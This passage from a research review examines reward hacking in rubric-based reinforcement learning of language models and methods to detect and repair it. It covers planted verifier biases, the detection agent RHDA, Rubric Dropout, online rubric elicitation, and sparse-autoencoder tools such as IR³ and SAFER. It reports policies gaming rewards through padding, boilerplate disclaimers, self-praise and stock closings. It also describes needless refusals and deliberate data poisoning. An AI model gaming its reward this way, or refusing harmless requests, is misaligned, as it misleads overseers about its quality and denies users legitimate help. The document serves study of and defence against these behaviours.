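Mahmoud and colleagues call that reversal a rubric-design limitation rather than a verifier failure. With such a limitation, the verifier may apply every criterion correctly, but the criteria leave out something that matters. To test for it, they compared the base model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who didn't use it preferred the base model on 78.4%.

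The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters against 2,086, and covered more of what the question called for. They also contained more false claims and more padding.

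A stronger verifier reduced this problem but didn't remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one (these figures differ slightly from those in the table). In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak verifier and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even the science policy trained with the strong verifier won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the base model.

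These figures need some caution because the judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions, which included counting false claims and preferring a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors. An answer with three errors in 30 claims would therefore score lower than one with one error in ten, although the error rate is the same. This may have affected the results, since answers that met more criteria contained more errors but not a higher proportion of them. A patient who acts on the advice is still worse off with three errors than with one, but the policy's individual claims had not necessarily become less reliable.

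*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with other models. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical rubrics, then had two judges compare its answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. One judge preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and the other in 93.6%, so the medical result does not depend on Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions. But it may not extend to other subjects. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. In dialogue and creative writing, both preferred the trained policy.

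### What the rubrics asked for

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to the balance between presence-based and absence-based criteria. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the verifier must check. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria require an answer to avoid something, such as false statements or invented details.

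| Type | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The improvement in presence-based criteria added 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 points of reward, while the decline in absence-based criteria subtracted only 0.086 × 2.0 = 0.2. Even if the policy had violated every absence-based criterion, it would have lost 4.4 points and still gained about 9 overall. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can satisfy this criterion by adding the same sentence to every answer.

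The imbalance may be hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer contains but can't foresee every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Gunjal and colleagues ran into this difficulty earlier. When they removed the criteria that describe pitfalls, their policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models struggle to anticipate the mistakes that matter.

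Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is correlational. When a policy met more presence-based criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting absence-based criteria had no relationship with length. They did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, which would have tested whether the imbalance was the cause.

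*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to summing the scores for each criterion, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision by collecting easier points, as the full-dose answer does with the lenient verifier. When the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only when all the criteria in a group were met, the policy recovered about a third of the quality it had lost on physicians' criteria it had not trained on. Missing criteria could explain much of the remaining two-thirds, so the two explanations are compatible.

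### What explicit criteria contributed

With a single overall score, the panel could still have shown that the weak verifier overrated the policy, but not that disclaimers accounted for some of the increase or that the verifier kept accepting half-met requirements. Explicit criteria let the researchers see where the reward had gone wrong, although they also had to compare GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with better ones to find which criteria it misjudged.

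The imbalance between presence and absence is different because it is a property of the rubrics. Counting the weights before training would have shown that nine-tenths of the reward was for adding things. Mahmoud and colleagues counted them after they had the trained policy, so their count explains the failure but did not predict it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a prediction. Its researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the drop from the deletion was no larger than noise. The test showed, before any training, that the reward favours padding over sound decisions. But the researchers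 chose edits that imitated what trained policies do, so they already knew what to look for. Like Mu and colleagues' scoring of refusals, the test would work on an opaque reward.

None of this kept the policies from exploiting the rubrics, and the experiments can't show whether an opaque reward would have fared worse. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on overall scores from the same two verifiers. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with overall ratings, but they reported benchmark scores and did not track whether the training reward diverged from the quality of the answers. The strongest effect in the Scale study came from replacing GPT-4o-mini with a more accurate verifier, which did not change how readable the rubrics were.

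Finding the false credits also required three frontier models and a researcher who suspected a problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to a verifier to test whether an automated system can detect their exploitation from training records alone.

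## Detecting and repairing a hacked rubric

Investigators can't easily say when a policy began to exploit a verifier if they don't know what the verifier wrongly rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by planting the fault. Its training environment, CHERRL, gives each answer the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

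where J_clean is an ordinary rubric score from a language model. A second copy of the same model checks the answer for one chosen feature, such as praise of itself, and sets b to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. An answer with a clean score of 0.7 and no self-praise earns 0.7, while one with a clean score of 0.4 that praises itself earns 0.9. Nobody could find this fault by reading the rubric, because the bonus is not one of its criteria.

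### When the policies found the bonus

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They planted four preferences in each, and the policy exploited six of the eight combinations:

| Training data | What earned the bonus | Step when hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 |
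| HealthBench | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

They date the start of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the feature's share of top-scoring answers had each passed a threshold. Twelve pairs of thresholds gave slightly different dates, and the table shows the most common one. For the three-part layout, the dates ranged from step 301 to step 443, so that hack has no sharp beginning.

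The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 30% of bad ones praise themselves, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.3/0.7) = 0.58. Within each dataset, the policy took longer to find the bonus when the ratio was lower. The researchers suggest that the policy must move away from good answers to discover a feature with a low ratio, which takes more training. This pattern is tentative because there were only three runs per dataset. The size of the bonus also matters. Hacking with "feel free" began at step 133 with the smallest bonus, 0.3, and at step 70 with the largest, 1.

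The hacks that appeared last lowered performance the most. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. It scored 43.2 when the reward included a bonus for polite closings, and 36.1 when it included a bonus for self-praise. A team that checked only the first few hundred steps would have missed the self-praise hack.

### Dating a hack from training records

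The same study introduces the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model that can read training records and run calculations on them. It is given the step, prompt, answer, total reward and rubric, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a feature that the policy may be exploiting and counts how often it appears at different steps. It then searches more closely around the point where the feature becomes common. In one run it identified the "feel free" closings, measured their rise and named step 91, which matches the reference date.

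The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, and with a simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps. The errors below are totals over the six hacked runs. The second column counts only the distance outside the range of dates given by the 12 threshold pairs.

| Detector | Error against the reference date, in steps | Error outside the range | Runs missed |
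|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 in three runs | 172 in three runs | 3 |

The first and third rows use the same language model, so RHDA's search procedure probably accounts for much of the difference. The procedure costs about 5 cents per run.

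These results don't show how often RHDA raises false alarms, because the policy hacked the reward in every test run. A detector that always reported hacking would also have caught every case. The obvious controls would have been the two runs in which the policy never found the bonus and the runs with a clean reward. One of the six test runs was also not a fresh test, because the researchers had tried a version of the agent on it during development.

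RHDA also analysed finished runs, where it could compare early answers with fully hacked ones. When the researchers severely limited its tool calls, it often placed the start of the hacking near the end of training, when the hack was already obvious. A team that wants to stop a run early would need evidence that the method works on records of unfinished runs.

RHDA receives the rubric, but the researchers did not test it without one. In the searches they describe, it found the hacks by comparing answers and counting phrases, which it could also have done with an opaque reward. It was given only the total reward, not the verdicts on each criterion that let Mahmoud and colleagues trace false credit to particular criteria. The study is therefore good evidence that training records can reveal hacking, but it can't show whether explicit criteria help.

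RHDA was better at dating hacks than at describing them. One version attributed the polite closings to "verbosity inflation", and another labelled the "feel free" run "length inflation", although it cited the phrase as evidence. Verbosity was not among the planted preferences. The answers may well have become longer, but an engineer who responded with a length penalty would have left the planted bonus in place. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet dated the hacks less accurately, but its descriptions were close to the planted feature in all six runs, which may be more useful for repair than an exact date. The CHERRL researchers left repair to future work.

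### Dropping criteria at random

A team may be able to make a rubric harder to exploit without knowing what is wrong with it. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed criterion is easy to exploit because any shortcut that satisfies it earns the same credit at every training step. For example, if many rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, a policy can satisfy them all by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step. It always keeps at least three criteria, and it scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria so that their rewards remain comparable.

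Under the bicarbonate rubric with the lenient verifier and no dropout, the dangerous full-dose answer always beats the cautious one, by 0.59 to 0.41. If dropout keeps three of the six criteria, the full-dose answer wins under 14 of the 20 possible selections, ties under two and loses under four. Dropout makes the reward less consistent, but it still favours the dangerous answer more often than not.

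Yang and colleagues give a partial explanation of why this might favour better answers. Let f be the probability of dropping a criterion and ℓₖ the number of points by which an answer beats the group's average on criterion k. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the answer's total lead has the following mean and variance over the random selections:

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k \ell_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k \ell_k^2$$

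Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of six. With f at 0.5, both have an average lead of 3, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Training therefore rewards the broadly better answer more reliably. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. Noise tends to average out, so the model could still learn a template that earns credit on thousands of prompts.

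To measure hacking, every 20 steps they had each policy answer questions from a different benchmark. Both GPT-4o-mini, the training verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. A constant bias in either judge can't make one score rise while the other falls, so they looked for that divergence instead of relying on the size of the gap between the scores. The table shows the average score Claude gave between steps 400 and 600, in per cent. The last column shows the highest score the policy trained on the full rubric reached at any step.

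| Subject and policy size | Full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Full rubric, best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |

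Dropout usually helped late in training, and more in science than in medicine. However, nearly every figure comes from a single run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 50% dropout run for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, so the gain over the full rubric disappeared. The small gains in medicine could easily be due to chance.

Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. In every row, the best step with the full rubric beats the late average with dropout, so stopping in time would have helped more than dropout did. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because it picks the best of about 30 measurements. A team would also need to know when to stop, and using Claude to judge that costs 20 times as much as using the training verifier. The gap that Mahmoud and colleagues calculate from the policy's own probabilities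 might be a cheaper guide.

False credit also remained common. For the largest medical policy, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% when half the criteria were dropped. In science, it fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Claude was still grading against a rubric, so these scores would not reflect any fault that the benchmark's criteria left out.

A rubric may also contain several criteria that reward the same content. One on a child's elbow injury has three about the age after which the injury becomes rare. If dropout removes each with probability 0.5, at least one of the three remains seven times in eight, and that content is still rewarded. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped whole groups. This raised Claude's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain came from the medical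 experiment, which they ran twice, and is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging both runs of each method gives a gain of 0.85 points.

As with AutoRule, none of this requires anyone to read the criteria. Dropout needs a reward with separate parts, which an opaque reward could also have. The grouping depends on the criteria's wording, but a program does it.

### Adding criteria during training

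In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a language model, o3-mini, writes new criteria as the policy trains, whereas dropout leaves the rubric's wording unchanged. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from either the starting model or the policy one step earlier. o3-mini's instructions are to look for useful differences that the rubric misses and for signs that an answer is gaming it. The method then merges duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones before updating the policy.

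They give a formal reason to expect this to help. Suppose the true objective is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. If g_true and g_rubric are the directions in which the true objective and the rubric would push the policy, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le C \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

where C depends on the policy. If the missing criteria have weights of 4 and 2, adding the first lowers the bound from 6C to 2C. This assumes that o3-mini writes a criterion that really belongs to the true objective, gives it the right weight, and that the verifier grades it correctly. A badly written criterion could make matters worse.

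Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards. These results are for the version that compares against the policy one step earlier. The first three columns show win rates in per cent, and the GPQA-Diamond column shows accuracy after separate training on expert science questions.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
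| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Rubric written by o3-mini | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Rubric written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

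The new criteria improved on the fixed human rubric on every reported measure, and comparing pairs of answers worked better than looking at one answer at a time. But the gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after correcting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. Training on the human rubric alone raised the uncorrected win rate by 16.4 points and left the corrected rate almost unchanged.

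None of these figures measures hacking. Rezaei and colleagues did not track whether the training reward rose while an independent judgement of the same answers fell. They sorted the new criteria by theme, and the theme concerned with gaming accounted for only 7.7% of samples. Most of the other common themes covered qualities such as practicality, clear organisation or evidence. The policies may therefore have improved because of better guidance, whether or not the new criteria closed any loopholes.

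### What a penalty has to do

A designer who has seen an exploit can add a criterion against it. Yang and colleagues mention RIFL, a method that adds a fixed set of penalties for known failures, and point out that somebody has to write them. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, o3-mini may assign only positive weights, so it has to reward answers for avoiding a fault. One of its criteria is that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

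With GRPO, rewarding avoidance and penalising the fault have the same effect. Let S be an answer's points from the other criteria, W their total weight, w the weight of the new criterion, and b equal to 1 if the answer contains the fault and 0 otherwise. The two rewards are

$$\frac{S + w(1-b)}{W+w} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{S - wb}{W}$$

The rewards under both wordings depend on the answer only through S − wb, and GRPO removes every other difference between them when it rescales rewards within each group of answers. The choice of wording therefore matters only if the verifier grades one more accurately than the other.

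The penalty's weight matters more. If self-praise earns undeserved credit on two criteria worth 3 points each, a penalty of 4 still leaves the policy 2 points better off. The verifier must also recognise the fault, but it may be the same model that wrongly gave credit for it. Khalifa and colleagues' penalty avoided this problem because a program could detect every cheat.

To test repair directly, researchers could take a policy that had begun to exploit a rubric, add a criterion against the exploit, continue training, and check whether the exploit disappeared and whether another replaced it. None of these studies did this. The reference panel could help, since new false credit on other criteria would show which ones the policy had started to exploit.

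### A list or an overall judgement

Critics of rubrics can argue that a short list is easier to exploit than an overall judgement. A policy can earn points for disclaimers and headings while ignoring whatever the list omits, whereas a judge asked for an overall rating can mark down padding or a dangerous recommendation. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges without a rubric usually preferred the untrained model, so they did detect something the criteria missed.

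However, those judges never supplied the reward, so no policy could learn their weaknesses. An overall rating from the same model with the same instructions is also a fixed target. Ackermann and colleagues' policies learned to fool a judge that gave a single score, so doing without a list doesn't protect a weak judge either.

Rezaei and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more directly. The human rubric did better than an overall rating on all nine of their measures, but people had put knowledge into it that the rating lacked. A fairer comparison uses the rubric that o3-mini wrote, since o3-mini also gave the ratings. That rubric did better than the rating on seven measures, worse on one and equally well on one, and most of the differences were small. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the answers against the rubric. The comparison gives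 no sign that rubrics make policies worse, but it measures the quality of the answers, not how much false credit they earned.

Defenders of lists can reply that a list is easier to correct. If a policy exploits one criterion, an engineer can rewrite that criterion and leave the others as they are. Engineers can also edit the instructions of an overall judge, but the side effects are harder to foresee. In AutoRule, for example, one instruction to the verifier about conciseness affected the verdicts on all 25 rules.

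This advantage depends on finding the right criterion and on having few enough to review. Rezaei and colleagues' method adds about eight criteria each time it processes a prompt. Three passes through their 1,500 general prompts would produce some 36,000 criteria, and each would affect training before anyone had read it. In practice, one language model is amending the rubric for another, though an engineer could still search the criteria after a failure.

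### Showing the reward to the policy

In ordinary rubric training, designers give the criteria to the verifier and only the prompt to the policy, which learns from the rewards. Designers and auditors can therefore read the rubric without giving the policy a list of things to exploit.

Showing the policy sound criteria can improve its answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with their untrained medical policy. But showing it a fault in the verifier could let it exploit that fault immediately. The CHERRL researchers tested something close to this by asking the untrained policy to produce each feature that earned a bonus. It succeeded in 100% of trials for the chosen words, 98.7% for polite closings, 95% for self-praise and 66% for the three-part layout.

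The policy could therefore praise itself on request from the start, but it took more than 450 training steps to begin doing so for reward. Hiding the bonus delayed the hack but did not prevent it. None of these studies compared a policy trained with the rubric visible to one trained without it, so it is unclear whether seeing ordinary criteria would mainly help a policy meet them or help it find answers that only appear to meet them.

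## Reading the exploited features out of an opaque reward

Rubrics and rule sets require someone to write down what earns reward. A team can instead keep an opaque reward model and look for the exploited features afterwards. Two recent methods do this with sparse autoencoders, which SARM also uses to build its score. IR³ starts from a trained policy and infers what the policy seems to have been rewarded for. SAFER examines the reward model itself and uses the results to change the preference data.

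### Reconstructing a reward from a policy's answers

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, assume that an investigator can sample answers from a language model before and after reinforcement learning, but has neither the reward model nor the training records. Let π₀ be the original model, π_E the trained one and β the strength of the penalty for drifting away from π₀. If training has fully maximised the reward minus this penalty, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

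$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that became more likely must therefore have had higher rewards. If training doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, their rewards differ by β ln 4, or about 1.39β.

To estimate R, Beigi and colleagues train a separate network with 98 million parameters. It sees one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and must pick out the trained model's answer y⁺:

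$$P(y^+) = \frac{\exp(R(y^+))}{\exp(R(y^+)) + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \exp(R(y_j^-))}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry model from two answers to five. If the network gives the trained model's answer a score of 2 and the other four a score of 0, it picks correctly with probability 0.65.

The reconstruction can only reflect what training changed. If the policy has not yet learned to exploit a flaw in its reward model, the flaw doesn't affect its answers, so IR³ can't detect it. A side effect of training that earned no reward would also look like rewarded behaviour. Many rewards can fit the same answers, so *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards, whose spread indicates how uncertain the reconstruction is. Beigi and colleagues infer a single reward and argue that it only has to explain the change in behaviour.

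They tested the reconstruction on Llama-2-7B policies trained with five known reward models. It agreed with the original reward on which of two answers was better 83.8% to 87.8% of the time, and the rank correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 (the abstract gives only the 0.89). New policies trained on the reconstruction won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the original policies. The reconstruction is therefore a good general substitute, but it disagrees with the original reward on about one pair in seven, and some of those pairs could include the answers an investigator cares about.

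### Which features count as hacking

Beigi and colleagues then train a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of the reconstruction. If h is the list of activations there, the reward is w · h plus a constant, so splitting h into features also splits the reward. The autoencoder minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(w \cdot h - w \cdot \hat h)^2$$

where ĥ is its approximation of h. The second term penalises errors that would change the reward. As in SARM, each feature then contributes its strength times a fixed weight.

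To find the features responsible for a hack, the investigator supplies about 100 to 500 examples of it. If H̄ᵢ is feature i's average contribution on these examples, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on the answers used to train the autoencoder, the hacking index is

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The method flags a feature if H̄ᵢ is positive and the index exceeds 2. Suppose a feature for restating the question usually contributes 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.6 on hacked answers. Its index is 2.5, so the method flags it. A helpfulness feature that rises from 1.0 to 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an index of only 0.4.

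The index can also flag anything else that the hacked examples have in common. Needless refusals tend to follow requests that sound dangerous, so a feature that responds to dangerous-sounding words might exceed the threshold. Comparing each hacked answer with a good answer to the same prompt would reduce this risk.

The method flagged 22 features for over-long answers and 19 for needless refusals. GPT-4o named each feature after reading the 100 passages that activated it most, using descriptions such as redundant restatement and hedging. But all of these passages came from the hacked examples, so a feature for detailed explanation that is just as active in good answers could have been named "verbose elaboration".

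The flagged features' total contribution, R_hack, also serves as a detector. These figures are the probability that a hacked example scores higher than one that isn't hacked:

| Type of hacking | Flagged features | Proxy reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with a known true reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Over-long answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Needless refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

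The abstract claims a precision above 90%, a different measure that depends on the investigator's alarm threshold. The flagged features also had an advantage over the proxy reward because Beigi and colleagues chose them using labelled examples of the same hack.

### Four repairs

Subtracting R_hack from the reconstructed reward leaves R_clean. Beigi and colleagues use the two parts in four ways, three of which continue reinforcement learning from the hacked policy with a penalty for drifting away from it:

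| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| A | Maximise R_clean |
| B | Maximise R_clean − η R_hack |
| C | Maximise R_clean while keeping average R_hack below a limit, typically 10–20% of its original value |
| D | Sample 16 answers per prompt, pick the best by B's formula, discard it if R_hack is too high, and train the policy to imitate the rest |

Suppose a padded answer has a clean reward of 1.0 and a hacking reward of 0.8, while a plain answer has 0.9 and 0.1. The original reward scores the padded answer higher, by 1.8 to 1.0. Method A still scores it higher, by 1.0 to 0.9, but method B with η = 1 scores the plain answer higher, by 0.8 to 0.2. Method B also does more harm if a label is wrong. If a feature named "unnecessary caveats" actually responds to warnings about drug interactions, method A stops rewarding those warnings and method B penalizes them.

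The table compares the repairs with the hacked policy and the two strongest alternatives. The first two results columns come from the synthetic task, the third from over-long answers, and the last two from refusals.

| Training | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked policy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
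| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | – | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Method A | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Method B | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Method C | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Method D | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

These are large improvements, and the higher true reward on the synthetic task can't come from fooling the reconstruction. Beigi and colleagues call D consistently the weakest of their four methods, but its reported win rate of 71.8% doesn't fit that description and may be a misprint. They also claim that the repairs keep general abilities within 3% of the original model's, but the general knowledge and mathematics scores they report are for policies trained on the full reconstruction, before any repair. Those policies lost less than one percentage point.

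The experiment doesn't show that the repairs needed sparse features, because none of the alternatives used the labelled hacks. A fairer comparison would be an ordinary classifier trained on the same few hundred examples, with its output subtracted from the reward. As with Rubric Dropout, nobody needed to read the features either.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a control that IR³ lacks. The method works directly on reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It labels steps that are wrong but score highly, finds the sparse features that differ most between these steps and all others, and averages the score over those features, weighted by how often they occur. For example, if a step scores 0.9 with a feature on and 0.4 with it off, and the feature is on in 20% of steps, the adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5.

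Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04, while adjusting randomly chosen features hardly changed them. Many random features are probably inactive on any given step, so random features as active as the selected ones would have been a stricter control. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH problems and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores only to choose among steps proposed by a fixed policy. They did not train a policy on those scores, so the experiment could not show whether one would learn new exploits.

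### Finding safety features in a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons concerning safety. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. To find the features that matter for safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the preferred answers (hᵢ⁺) and all the rejected ones (hᵢ⁻), and calculated

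$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 60 and 20 and a C of 20, the score is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that it rated 5.

These features give every comparison in the data a safety score. It is high if features with positive sᵢ are more active in the preferred answer and features with negative sᵢ in the rejected one, adjusted for length. Shi and colleagues poisoned the data by swapping the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, and cleaned it by deleting the lowest-scoring ones. They then trained new reward models and measured their accuracy on the safety and chat questions in RewardBench. Each cell gives safety first and chat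 second:

| Reward model and change | Unchanged data | Random choice | Chosen by reward gap | Chosen by SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 5% swapped | 92.3 / 89.4 | 92.8 / 84.1 | 77.7 / 57.5 | 71.8 / 91.3 |
| 3 billion, 5% swapped | 94.9 / 89.1 | 93.9 / 84.6 | 81.1 / 54.5 | 75.1 / 90.5 |
| 1 billion, 4% deleted | 92.3 / 89.4 | 93.0 / 91.1 | 92.8 / 88.8 | 94.2 / 90.8 |
| 3 billion, 4% deleted | 94.9 / 89.1 | 94.3 / 92.7 | 94.5 / 91.9 | 96.5 / 90.9 |

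The poisoning results are strong evidence that the 32 features pick out comparisons that teach safety, because safety accuracy collapsed and chat accuracy did not. Having GPT-4o-mini rank the comparisons for the smaller model was much less effective, with safety accuracy still at 91.9 after 5% of labels were swapped.

Cleaning had a much smaller effect. The smaller model gained 1.9 points, but its accuracy varied by nearly 1.8 points across different amounts of random deletion. The larger model's gain is more convincing, because SAFER beat random deletion by about a point or more at almost every amount tried.

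The cleaning may also delete good labels. In one comparison, a user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the preferred answer gave writing advice while the rejected one refused. One of SAFER's safety features was more active in the refusal, which lowers the comparison's score and makes deletion more likely. But the comparison teaches a reward model not to favour the needless refusals that IR³ treats as hacking. Shi and colleagues report only one overall safety score, so it's unclear whether cleaning made their models more tolerant of such refusals. They trained no policies, so SAFER has not been shown to reduce reward hacking.

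### Whether the labels fit

SAFER's top-ranked feature, 1472, shows how a label can mislead. Its sᵢ is 0.59, so it is more active in preferred answers, which SAFER counts as safe, but GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Feature 11702 counts as unsafe, but a human described it as responding to text about avoiding violence and showing respect. It may respond to needless caution, since one of its examples is a rejected answer that refuses to give tips for a video game.

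Both labels identify the topic but not whether the feature is good or bad. This doesn't affect SAFER's scores, because SAFER determines that from the data. But an engineer who reduced the weight of feature 1472 because of its description could make the reward model less safe.

Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 500 random features with people's ratings. More than 80% were identical, and none differed by more than 2. However, GPT-4o and the people saw the same selected passages, so their agreement supports the ratings of those passages but doesn't show what activates the features elsewhere.

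Sensible descriptions of features are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose features had to stay close to random starting directions. These scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and were just as good for editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Accuracy did fall when Zhang and colleagues put a random layer into SARM, so learned features have some value, but a plausible label can't establish that the model uses the feature.

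Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three common autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them. The TopK design, which IR³ and SAFER use, recovered 43%, but it too found almost only the most frequent features. An exploit that is rare in the autoencoder's training data might therefore have no feature of its own.

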